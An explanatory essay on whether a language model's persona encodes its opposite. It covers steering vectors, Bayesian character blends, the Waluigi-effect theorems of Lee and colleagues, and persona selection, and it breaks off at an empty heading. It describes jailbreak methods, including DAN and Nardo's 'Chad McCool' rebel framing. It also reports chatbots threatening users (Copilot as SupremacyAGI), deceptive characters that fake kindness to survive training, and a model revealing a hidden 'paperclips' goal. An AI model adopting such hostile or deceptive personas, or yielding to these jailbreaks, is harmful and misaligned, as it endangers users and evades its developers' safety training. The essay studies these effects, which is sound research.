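# Does a language model's persona encode its opposite, and how could one test for a latent negative character?

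## What a persona is, and four meanings of "encodes its opposite"

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into chatbots by training them further to write as one character, usually a helpful and polite assistant. Researchers call the character a model presents in its text its persona. Since 2023 some of them have argued that giving a model a persona also creates the opposite one, or at least makes it easier to bring out, so that a developer who trains a kind assistant gets a cruel one too. Others think the model could already produce the cruel character before anyone trained the assistant, because the text it learned from contains many villains. Still others think the cruel character is ordinary role-play, which the model produces when a user's words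 call for it.

Chatbots sometimes slip out of their personas, but a single episode rarely settles which of these accounts is right. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a user of Microsoft's Copilot complained to it in February 2024 about its "new name, SupremacyAGI" and a legal duty to worship it, both of which the user had made up. Copilot answered as SupremacyAGI, called itself the user's superior and master, and threatened people who objected. Microsoft patched the problem within days. The episode could be the polite assistant's opposite breaking through, a stock evil computer from science fiction, or a chatbot going along with a game the user had set up.

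### From many authors to one character

A language model is first trained only to predict text. Developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next word given the words so far (strictly over tokens, which can be parts of words). To generate text, a program draws one word from this distribution, appends it to the passage and repeats.

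The next word of a text depends on who is writing it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person likely to have written the passage, and that these inferences then shape what it generates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from an Anthropic base model. Given the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, the model had David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance. Models have also identified real authors from their writing. When a writer for Understanding AI pasted 143 words of a colleague's recent article into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the model named the colleague, although the article was newer than the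 model.

A base model has no default character, which makes it awkward to use. If asked "What's the capital of France?", it may well continue with more quiz questions, since lists of such questions are common online. If the prompt labels the question "User" and then adds the label "Assistant", an answer becomes the most likely continuation. Longer prompts define the character in more detail. Marks and colleagues mention an early Anthropic assistant made from a base model and a prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully.

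Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, keeps the model in character without such a prompt. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers and used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well, to train the model toward the answers they preferred. Developers usually add a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that names and describes the assistant. A persona can therefore come from training, a prompt or both. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use "character" for much the same thing, something person-like that at least appears to have stable dispositions. They note that one model can simulate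 many characters and still have a default.

Fine-tuning may fix a model's default persona only loosely. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. If the chatbot's final answer is generated a second time, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. On their account, a conversation narrows the range of possible characters without ever settling on one. They were mainly describing base models, but later measurements on fine-tuned models point the same way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' internal states across the roles. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, which lay at one extreme.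 Lu and colleagues concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to that region.

Marks and colleagues summarise this picture as selection, in which a base model learns to simulate many characters and later training picks out one and refines it. They are unsure how complete the picture is, and one of their experiments complicates it. They wrote a user message that offered two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water, with a coin flip to choose between them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict how the coin landed. The model gave 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across fifty variants, its base model mostly stayed near an even split. Fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions outside the assistant's own lines, which would be unexpected if training simply selected a character.

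### Activations, directions and steering

Some evidence about personas comes from inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. One can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a trait, such as affection.

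Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found such a direction using two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the difference added to its activations, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding or subtracting a direction in this way is called steering.

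A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a version that averages over hundreds of pairs, and this remains a standard recipe; *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) follows it too. If a(x) stands for the activations on text x at some layer, the direction is

v = (mean of a(x) over texts with the trait) − (mean of a(x) over texts without it).

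Steering replaces the activations h with h + m·v, where m sets the strength. Reading leaves the model unchanged and computes the projection of h on v, which measures how far the current text lies toward the trait. When the trait is a character or part of one, v is a persona direction. Lu and colleagues computed a persona direction that runs from the average role to the default assistant and steered against it. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After mild steering away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

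Steering a model shows that a character can be produced in it, but only reading its activations without steering gives evidence about whether any of that character is already present.

### Four claims

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) named the idea that a persona brings its opposite with it after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) has since given it a mathematical form. The usual statements of the idea combine several claims that call for different evidence. In Nardo's definition, once a model has a property, the exact opposite becomes easier to elicit. Nardo's example goes further and describes a chatbot that already is a mixture of two characters. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* entry begins with models that users can easily prompt into the opposite personality,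 but its example is a character who at some point announces a reversal, with no mention of a prompt.

| Claim | What it asserts about the opposite character |
|---|---|
| Competence | The model can write it when asked. |
| Reach | Having the persona lowers its elicitation cost, that is, how much prompting or training it takes to bring it out. |
| Representation | Researchers can read it from the activations while the model behaves well. |
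| Character | It is organised and lasting, and it shows itself unasked. |

Nardo gives the example of an assistant that dislikes croissants. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to decline to recommend croissants and to suggest bacon and eggs instead. The persona's counterpart, the character with the opposite of its defining traits, loves croissants. The example is useful because loving croissants is harmless. If the model began to insult its users, the insults would suggest a general bad character, meaning a broadly harmful persona that isn't the opposite of any particular persona, rather than the counterpart.

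The competence claim, that a model can write a character opposite to its persona, is hardly disputed, unlike the other three. A model whose persona dislikes croissants can write a story about a baker who adores them, and the roles that Lu and colleagues elicited by prompt included a demon and a saboteur. The portrayals can be worse for villains, however. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and another model scored how faithful the portrayals were. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones, and the worst failures involved traits such as deceit and manipulation. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but they compared characters within finished chat models and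 had no base models as a control. The baker story is no evidence that the persona's dislike of croissants contributed to it, since a model without that persona would write the story just as well.

Reach depends on a comparison between the fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to put a number on elicitation cost. They filled a prompt with examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as, say, a psychopath would, and tracked the probability that the model's next answer would match. It stayed low at first, climbed steeply around a transition point, and levelled off, all within 128 examples. Their formula for the odds of a trait c against its absence c′, given the examples x, is

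log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The first term on the right is the model's starting inclination, and the second is the evidence from the examples. The transition comes where they cancel, so steering moves the transition point by shifting the first term. The fitted formula predicted held-out probabilities closely, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas in Llama 3.1 8B.

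For the croissant assistant, the measure is the number of examples of croissant-loving answers needed to turn the model into a devotee. Say the count was 40 before fine-tuning. The reach claim predicts that training against croissants lowers it, perhaps to 10, because the training raised the devotee's starting odds or made each example count for more. One would naturally expect the count to rise instead, perhaps to 100. A fall alone would not show that the training had a special effect on the opposite. If the model also needed fewer examples to become a pirate or a person who hates tea, the training had made the assistant easier to change in general. Bigelow and colleagues did not run this comparison; their personas were traits that ordinary chat models already suppress. Evidence from jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, is limited in the same way. Lu and colleagues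 found that prompts assigning a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the bare questions. This shows that a bad character can be easy to elicit, but not whether the good persona made it easier.

In the representation sense, the croissant assistant still recommends bacon and eggs, but a researcher finds the devotee in its activations. The researcher would build a direction from texts by devotees and texts by people indifferent to croissants, then project the assistant's activations onto it while the assistant gives its usual answers. Any sentence that rejects croissants is still about croissants, so the topic alone could change the projection. The projection would therefore have to be larger than that of a model without the persona processing the same words.

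There is good evidence, at least from one case, that activations can reveal a character before behaviour does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. They split GPT-4o's activations into about two million components, each with its own direction. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of good and bad code, or good and bad health advice. With 5% bad examples, the component's activity had already risen substantially, while the model still scored 0% on their tests for misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The study is weak evidence for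 a counterpart, though, because the character was a generally nasty one and the developers had trained the model on bad examples.

The character claim requires the most evidence. For example, the croissant assistant might be helping a user plan a rail journey and, unprompted, start routing the trip past bakeries. It would keep this up when the subject changed to hotels and do the same in new conversations with other users. Its other tastes would fit too, such as a fondness for butter and a low opinion of bacon. A single outburst of "I love croissants" would fall well short, as would a croissant devotee that appears only after a user has spent twenty messages coaxing it out, however vivid it is.

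Part of the argument over this claim is about minds. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath, and that a nasty reply is no sign of an entity with its own agenda. The philosopher David Chalmers, in an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, argues that Claude does not role-play its assistant persona but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replies that when the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, it would be odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. We can test the croissant assistant without settling this dispute. Keeling and Street propose that a character's mental states are real to the extent that attributing them makes the conversation easier to predict. Even people who reject this view of mental states can use prediction as a test. If assuming that the assistant has a devotee's character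 predicts its behaviour in new conversations better than a list of its separate slips does, that is some evidence for the character claim.

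## The view that a persona brings its opposite with it

In March 2023, when a chatbot's character often came from a prompt alone, Nardo published the essay that named the Waluigi effect on the forum LessWrong. Prompt writers had noticed that a model answered questions better if the prompt first introduced the person answering, say Alice, as smart and honest. Nardo's explanation was that people described that way on the internet usually do give better answers. On this account, exaggeration backfires because it makes the text look like fiction. If the prompt gives Jane an IQ of 9,000, she resembles a fictional genius, and fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is 100% true doesn't help, because the model can treat that sentence as fiction too. So when a developer writes that Bob hates croissants, the model treats the sentence as the start of a document to continue,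 not as an order to Bob.

### Rules, villains and reversed signs

Nardo imagines a novel that opens with Bob declaring his dislike of croissants. A reader might guess that it is a dystopia with a breakfast police, in which Bob secretly loves croissants and ends up leading the uprising, or that it is a romance or an advertisement, in which he means what he says. A language model's predictions blend the honest Bob with the pretender. Nardo thinks the same happens outside fiction. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there discuss them, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that the country has some. A model trained on such texts learns that rules and violations occur together, and it extends the pattern to new rules. The argument therefore predicts a counterpart that is more rebellious than evil.

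How far the pattern extends depends on the kind of text. Trolls break some forums' rules for fun, but people mostly follow the rules of a financial advice forum. The argument also fits prompts better than fine-tuning, because a system prompt that forbids croissants contains a rule, while an assistant fine-tuned on thousands of bacon recommendations may never have seen the rule in words. The genre a model infers can also change with its training data. In 2023 there were few transcripts of real assistants to learn from, so models drew on novels and forums. A model trained on millions of conversations in which the assistant stays helpful to the end should be less likely to predict an unmasking, although the web now also has many accounts of chatbots that misbehaved, such as Bing's Sydney.

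Nardo argues that describing a hero to a language model raises the probability of the hero's opposite. Most plots have an antagonist, and readers can often guess the antagonist by inverting the hero. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family. They then meet Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs, wants money and furs, and has no children. She is more likely to appear in this story than in an arbitrary one, and a language model trained on enough plots can predict this as readers do.

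Describing a hero makes a villain more likely to appear somewhere in the text, but the Waluigi effect requires the opposite to be within the same character. In *101 Dalmatians*, Cruella is a separate character, and her arrival doesn't make Roger more likely to start skinning puppies. If anything, a hero who has a villain to oppose is less likely to become one. The storytelling argument supports an opposite inside the assistant only when combined with plots in which the hero is secretly a traitor, and those are rarer than plots with villains.

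The argument that has drawn the most attention is about the cost of description. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, so picking one trait from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose a persona consists of 20 traits at 10 bits each, or 200 bits in all. Describing an equally detailed villain from nothing would also take about 200 bits. But someone who already has the persona can describe its opposite with one more bit, the answer to "reverse them all?" Nardo writes this as

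K(counterpart | persona) ≪ K(counterpart),

where K is the length of the shortest description. Traits such as politeness and deceit are complicated concepts, whereas the sign of a trait, whether the character has it or its reverse, is a single bit. A developer therefore does nearly all the work of specifying the villain while specifying the hero, and a user gets the villain almost free.

Reversing every trait of a persona doesn't produce what people mean by its opposite. A typical assistant is polite, knowledgeable, fluent in English and inclined to answer the question. With every trait reversed, it would be a rude, ignorant character who speaks no English and ignores what people ask. Villains in fiction usually share most of the hero's traits and differ in a few important ones. DAN, the best-known early jailbreak of ChatGPT, produced a character who was still friendly and informative but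 ignored OpenAI's rules. A description of the opposite therefore has to specify which traits flip. With 20 traits there are about a million possible selections, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If exactly three traits flip, there are 1,140 selections, and specifying one takes about 10 bits.

Twenty bits is still far fewer than 200, so the villain remains easy to describe once the hero exists. But a million characters are now that close to the persona, and the argument gives no reason to expect one of them in particular. Some personas also have several plausible opposites. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a chatbot that answers every message with the word "plant" has no obvious opposite. Some of Nardo's readers therefore suggested replacing "exact opposite" with the opposite that people would intuitively name. This version is easier to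 defend, since the model learned its contrasts from human writing. It also gives experimenters something definite to look for, because people can name the opposite before anyone runs the model. But it weakens the theory, because people have often written about the opposites that come readily to mind, so the model could probably produce them without any help from the persona.

Nardo adds that description length is only a stand-in for the quantity that matters, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to a character. A counterpart that takes one bit to specify, given the persona, has a probability of one half, while one that takes 20 bits has a probability of about one in a million. We can't determine which figure is closer by counting traits, because a real model doesn't spread its probability evenly over selections of traits.

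Training also adds a difficulty that the argument omits. A user who wants the opposite of a trained persona has to overcome the training as well as say what the opposite is. Suppose that overcoming the training takes 30 bits and naming the opposite takes one more. For the 200-bit persona, the total of 31 is far less than building the villain from nothing would take. For plain unkindness it is more, since a base model has already learned the word "unkind" and might need only 10 bits. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern. If easy sign changes produce a Waluigi effect, it should be strongest for elaborate and unusual personas and weak or absent for simple virtues, which are the subject of most of the public worry.

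### Do long conversations end with the counterpart?

Nardo goes on to make a bolder conjecture, which is that counterparts are attractors, states that a conversation tends to fall into and not leave. The reasoning starts from the picture of a model as a blend of characters. In symbols, the probability of the next piece of text is

P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) · P(next | text, c),

summed over characters c, and each new line changes the share P(c | text) by Bayes' rule. Polite people are always polite, Nardo says, while rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite. One rude line therefore rules out the polite character for good, but no number of polite lines rules out the rude one. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will eventually end with the counterpart, and pointed to examples of Bing's chatbot turning hostile and not turning back.

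The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Take a model that blends two characters and starts with a 10% share for the hostile one. Let the hostile character be rude in 5% of its turns and the polite one in 0.01%, since even polite people slip. Bayes' rule gives these shares:

| Conversation so far | Share of the hostile character |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One rude line | 98% |
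| 50 polite turns | 0.9% |
| 50 polite turns, then one rude line | 81% |
| 100 polite turns, then one rude line | 25% |

A single rude line at the start multiplies the odds in favour of the hostile character by 500 (5% divided by 0.01%), which is the sudden collapse Nardo describes. Each polite turn lowers the same odds only slightly, multiplying them by about 0.95, but the effect compounds. After 100 polite turns, a rude line is more likely to come from a polite character having a bad moment than from a hostile one.

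These gains and losses balance exactly when the model writes the text itself. In the first turn, the chance of a rude line is 0.5% from the hostile character plus 0.009% from the polite one, or about 0.51% in all. If a rude line appears, the hostile share jumps to 98%. Otherwise it slips from 10% to about 9.5%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 10%. The same is true at every later turn, so the share is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next turn always equals its current value. Since the share can't be negative, it can reach 98% in at most 0.10/0.98 of conversations, or a little over 10%, however long they run. In most of the conversations that reach 98%, the model would have been drawing on the hostile character from the start.

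So long conversations reveal a hostile character that was already in the blend, but they don't create one or make it more common. If chatbots become hostile more often than that character's starting share allows, something else must be causing it, and there are at least three candidates.

One is limited memory. A model reads only a fixed amount of recent text, its context window. In a follow-up essay, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo points out that once the window is full, GPT deletes a token from the beginning of the text each time it adds one to the end, so the evidence from old polite turns is lost. If the two-character model's window holds only 50 turns, the hostile share never drops much below 0.9%, and a rude line turns up about once in 1,900 turns. If the hostile character also stops pretending after its first rude line, its rude turns soon fill the window, leaving no polite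 ones. Under those assumptions, an endless conversation would almost certainly collapse.

In reply to readers, Nardo accepted the general objection and softened the claim, saying that collapse isn't inevitable and that the hostile character is only one of several states a model rarely leaves. Another is repeating the same word endlessly. A commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* went further, noting that a model gives every token some probability, so a hostile character can always switch back. The memory effect also shrinks quickly as the context window grows. With room for 200 turns, the hostile share could fall to about four in a million. Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands or more since Nardo wrote, so this explanation is much weaker for current chatbots than for those of 2023.

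The second candidate is that models update badly. The calculation assumes that a model weighs all its evidence correctly, but many small clues may be harder to track than one striking line. A model that overreacted to rudeness would drift toward the hostile character even with perfect memory. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fits closely, which suggests that the updating is roughly right, but they tested runs of consistent examples, not one contradictory line after many polite ones.

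The third candidate, and probably the most important, is the user. The martingale argument covers only text that the model generates from its own predictions, which excludes users' messages. If a user sends a message that is ten times as likely in a story about a secret rebel as in an ordinary chat, the hostile share rises from 10% to 53%. A second such message raises it to 92% and a third to 99%, even if the assistant hasn't been rude.

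Nardo recommends this as a method for jailbreaking. The user treats the chatbot as though it were already a rebel, for instance by telling it that they belong to the resistance and have come to set it free. According to Nardo, this works better than trying to trick or bully a well-behaved character into misbehaving, which is what most people imagine they have to do. Nardo wrote such a prompt, built around a character named Chad McCool, and reported that it readily got the chatbot to make claims that OpenAI had tried to filter out. But Nardo did not try the same plot on a model without the persona, so the result has the same limit as other evidence from jailbreaks.

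There is also little sign that the resulting character persists. One reader who tried the Chad McCool prompt on ChatGPT got a single harmful answer before the polite assistant returned, although the reader did not test this carefully. A user could also try to turn a hostile chatbot kind. Fiction has plenty of gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so the user could tell the chatbot that its act has fooled everyone and that it can now stop pretending. Nardo agreed that a few such secretly kind characters remain possible after the chatbot says something rude, but guessed that their share is small.

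The blend also matters for whether training can remove a counterpart. Nardo argued that it can't if the counterpart is deceptive, because a character who pretends to be polite gets the same ratings as one who is polite. Human raters would penalise the hostile character in the table above, since it reveals itself in one turn out of 20, but they would have no reason to penalise one that never slipped while they were watching. This is a fair worry, but it shows only that training might leave such a character's share unchanged. The Waluigi effect needs a reason why training would increase that share.

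### Characters that multiply

Lee and colleagues offer such a reason in a theorem they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P over outcomes, such as the possible next words, and treat the more likely outcomes as those the agent favours. The agent's utility for an outcome o is log P(o), which is also the score that training a language model on text maximises.

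A model then consists of several such agents, or components, combined by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula multiplies the characters' probabilities, whereas Nardo's blend takes a weighted average of them. Suppose one character recommends bacon, toast and croissants with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another with 10%, 20% and 70%. With equal weights, averaging gives toast a probability of 20%, while logarithmic pooling gives it 27%, because neither character gives it a very low probability. Many networks in effect multiply probabilities in this way, because they add up scores in the final layer before converting them to probabilities.

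Lee and colleagues call a combination stable if every component does at least as well, by its own utility, under the combined distribution as it would alone. Averaging can't make any component better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can make them all better off when there are at least three outcomes, though not for every set of components. They prove that if all components strictly benefit, then any model close enough to the original can be split into components that all benefit too. This result motivates the assumption, in their theorem on the counterpart, that training changes the overall distribution only slightly.

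The theorem uses a profile for each component, vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) minus its average under P. The profile is positive for outcomes the component favours more than usual and negative for those it disfavours. The inner product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the average of vᵢ(o) · vⱼ(o) under P. It is positive if two components broadly favour the same outcomes and negative if one broadly favours what the other disfavours. The norm ‖vᵢ‖ is the square root of ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ and measures how strong a component's preferences are. When the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the components' effects add up, and the log-probability of each outcome changes by approximately Σ Δβᵢ · vᵢ(o).

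Now raise the weight of one component, the benevolent "Luigi" or H, by δ, and require that the overall change in log-probabilities has a norm of at most ε. Theorem 19 of Lee and colleagues is

Σ_opposed (Δβᵢ)⁺ · |⟨vᵢ, v_H⟩| ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − (ε + ‖r‖)‖v_H‖ − Σ_aligned (Δβⱼ)⁻ · ⟨vⱼ, v_H⟩.

The left side adds up the weight gained by components that oppose Luigi, with each gain scaled by how strongly the component opposes him. On the right, δ‖v_H‖² is the push that Luigi's extra weight gives the model. The next term is the part of that push that may remain in the model's behaviour, where r is the approximation error, which is negligible when the weight changes are small. The last term is the part cancelled by components on Luigi's side losing weight. Opposing components must gain enough weight to cancel the rest.

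For example, let Luigi gain 0.10 in weight, with a norm of 1, and let the overall change be at most 0.02. Suppose that a single component W, the counterpart, opposes him with an inner product of −0.5, and that no component on his side loses weight. Leaving out r, W must gain at least

(0.10 × 1 − 0.02 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.16.

The counterpart gains more weight than Luigi because it pushes back only half as strongly as he pushes, so more of it is needed to cancel him.

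Lee and colleagues state this special case as a consequence of the theorem, but its conditions can't all hold at once. The weight changes must sum to zero. If Luigi gains 0.10 and no aligned component loses anything, the counterpart must lose at least 0.10, so it can't also gain 0.16. And if it loses 0.10, the model moves toward Luigi by 0.15, far beyond the permitted 0.02. The conditions conflict because the special case counts components with an inner product of zero as aligned, so they can't lose weight either.

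The general inequality still holds, and so does the example if the weight that Luigi and the counterpart gain comes from a neutral component, which assigns the same probability to every outcome and so has a profile of zero everywhere. Suppose this component loses 0.26 while Luigi gains 0.10 and the counterpart gains 0.16. The weights balance, and the neutral component's loss does not reduce the push. If the counterpart's profile is exactly −0.5 times Luigi's, the net change is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 times Luigi's profile, as the premise requires.

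The opposing components need not gain any weight if an aligned component can lose some instead. Suppose the model already contains a milder version of Luigi, with a profile 0.8 times as strong. Shifting a weight of 0.10 from this version to Luigi would again move the model by 0.02. It seems at least as natural for fine-tuning to turn a mildly kind character into a kinder one as to strengthen a kind and a cruel character together so that they cancel out.

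### What the premise does

The theorem depends entirely on the requirement that the model's behaviour stay close to the original. If Luigi gains weight and the behaviour hardly changes, something else must offset Luigi's effect. In the example, Luigi's extra weight would change the behaviour by at most 0.10 on its own. If the permitted change is also 0.10, the right side of the inequality drops to zero or below, and the counterpart need not gain any weight.

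A change of ε = 0.02 is tiny. Lee and colleagues show that it corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of about ε²/2, or 0.0002. That is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. Developers who train a persona usually want a much larger change, such as getting the model to answer a user's list of quiz questions instead of continuing the list.

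Lee and colleagues say they assume that each training step changes the model only slightly, but small steps are not enough. At each step, the behaviour also has to change by less than Luigi's added weight would change it on its own. Training adjusts a model in order to change its outputs, so it isn't obvious why it would keep adding weight to Luigi without the outputs changing to match. The theorem is most relevant to fine-tuning methods that penalise moving away from the original model. But such a penalty only limits the change, and training could stay within the limit by adding less weight to Luigi. The stability result doesn't solve this problem either. It establishes that models near a stable one are also stable, but it doesn't rule out stable models further away.

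The premise also limits what a stronger counterpart could do. Another of their results is that a small change in log-probabilities can change the probability of any event only a little. If hostile replies make up 1% of the model's output, a change of 0.02 can raise them to about 1.2% at most. The counterpart's weight has risen by 0.16, but one could hardly tell from the replies. Of the four claims about opposites, this is closest to representation, since the counterpart has become stronger inside the model without noticeably changing the model's behaviour.

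The theorem doesn't establish that a hostile prompt can now bring out the counterpart more easily. It describes one distribution over outcomes at a fixed point in a text, and a hostile prompt leads to a different distribution. Showing that more weight makes the counterpart easier to elicit would require an account of how prompts act on the weights, which Lee and colleagues do not give.

### Bringing the counterpart out to suppress it

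Lee and colleagues also draw a practical lesson, which they call "Waluigi shattering". According to their Theorem 21, a developer can reduce misbehaviour more by first bringing out the counterpart and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi.

The proof is geometric. Let A be a set of bad outcomes, and let g_A be the function that equals 1 − P(A) on A and −P(A) elsewhere. A small change of size ε reduces the probability of A most when it pushes the model directly against g_A. But the model can move only in directions spanned by its components' profiles, so the largest achievable reduction is ε times the length of the part of g_A within that span. If bringing out a new component adds a direction with a nonzero part u orthogonal to the old span, the square of that length grows by ⟨g_A, u⟩² / ‖u‖².

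For example, suppose that hostile replies have a probability of 1%, the usable part of g_A has length 0.06, and ε is 0.02. The developer can then lower this probability by 0.12 percentage points. If the counterpart contributes a new direction of length 0.05, the total length becomes √(0.06² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.078, and the developer can lower the probability by about 0.16 points. The reduction grows by about a third but remains small, as expected from an analysis of small changes.

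The appendix requires the counterpart to add a direction, but the version of the theorem in the main text omits this condition. In the theorem on raising Luigi's weight, the counterpart is already one of the model's components, so its profile lies in the old span and bringing it out would add no direction. The theorem on shattering requires a new counterpart. The two results therefore can't apply to the same counterpart in the same model, even though Lee and colleagues present the second as a response to the first.

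The comparison also favors shattering because the limit ε applies to the suppression step but not to the training that brought out the counterpart. That training presumably makes the model worse for a while and uses up some of the allowed change. With the same total allowance, a developer might do as well by training against the bad outcomes directly in a single step. Experiments on suppression in real models are needed to show whether the two-step method helps in practice.

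Lee and colleagues caution that the components need not be interpretable to people or correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model, and that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names. They do not identify a mechanism in any real model that would make a counterpart grow.

Another of their theorems shows why that would be difficult. Any distribution can be split into any number of different components in this way, so a model's outputs don't determine which components it has. One split may contain a component opposed to Luigi while another contains none. For instance, unless the model gives every outcome the same probability, one can split it into two slightly different versions of itself, which favour mostly the same outcomes and don't oppose each other. Requiring every component to strictly benefit would rule out nearly all such near-copies, but the counterpart theorem doesn't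 use that requirement. To apply the counterpart theorem to a chatbot, someone would have to identify its components by a method that doesn't depend on choosing a convenient split, then measure their weights before and after training.

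## The view that a general bad character was there before the persona

Researchers have since looked for components of this kind in real models by splitting the models' activations into parts and comparing the parts before and after fine-tuning. They have found some parts that correspond to bad characters, and they usually conclude that these characters existed before the assistant persona. During pretraining, when a model is first trained to predict text, it learns to write like villains, trolls and swindlers along with everyone else. If this fully explains the bad characters, a chatbot that turns cruel would have had the same capacity for cruelty whatever persona its developers had chosen.

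### Selecting from a stock of characters

Marks and colleagues state this view most fully. On their account, pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters. It includes many possible versions of the one labelled "Assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example, an input x with a desired output y, then acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. Versions that would probably answer x with y gain probability, and the others lose it. After n examples,

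P(c | training) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, c),

where c is a version of the Assistant. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues don't think fine-tuning does only this. It also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools.

The formula gives no extra weight to a character for being the opposite of the one in training. Suppose a base model gives 90% probability to a kind Assistant, 9% to an openly cruel one and 1% to a cruel one that always fakes kindness. Training on thousands of kind answers all but eliminates the openly cruel version. It can't eliminate the faker, as Nardo pointed out, but the faker's share rises only from 1% to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%.

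This account implies that any bad characters that appear in a chatbot should resemble the ones people have written about. For example, when Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI risk. Claude's training very probably didn't reward this goal, and the goal isn't the reverse of any trait in its persona. But the opening words already mentioned a secret goal, so the example is better evidence that models draw bad characters from existing writing than that a bad character was already there.

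Another of their examples comes closer to a persona with a counterpart. Researchers fine-tuned a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Training on a good character had made a bad one appear, but both characters and their dates come from the films. The selection account can therefore explain the result by what the model had learned about the films. Nardo's argument from storytelling can explain it too, since it also relies on pairs that already exist in fiction.

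Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse old characters because that is easier than building new ones. They compare it to evolution, which adapted one ancestral forelimb into various specialised limbs instead of growing new ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some experimental support. Researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits passed to the assistant. In some of these stories, friendly, helpful characters talked about crows when something triggered them. The stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant, so the transfer suggests that models use overlapping representations for the assistant and for people in stories.

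*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, with whatever values those fragments contain, rather than a single character taken whole from the stock. If so, some bad traits may belong to the assistant itself, and there may be no separate bad character to find.

### Insecure code and the characters who write it

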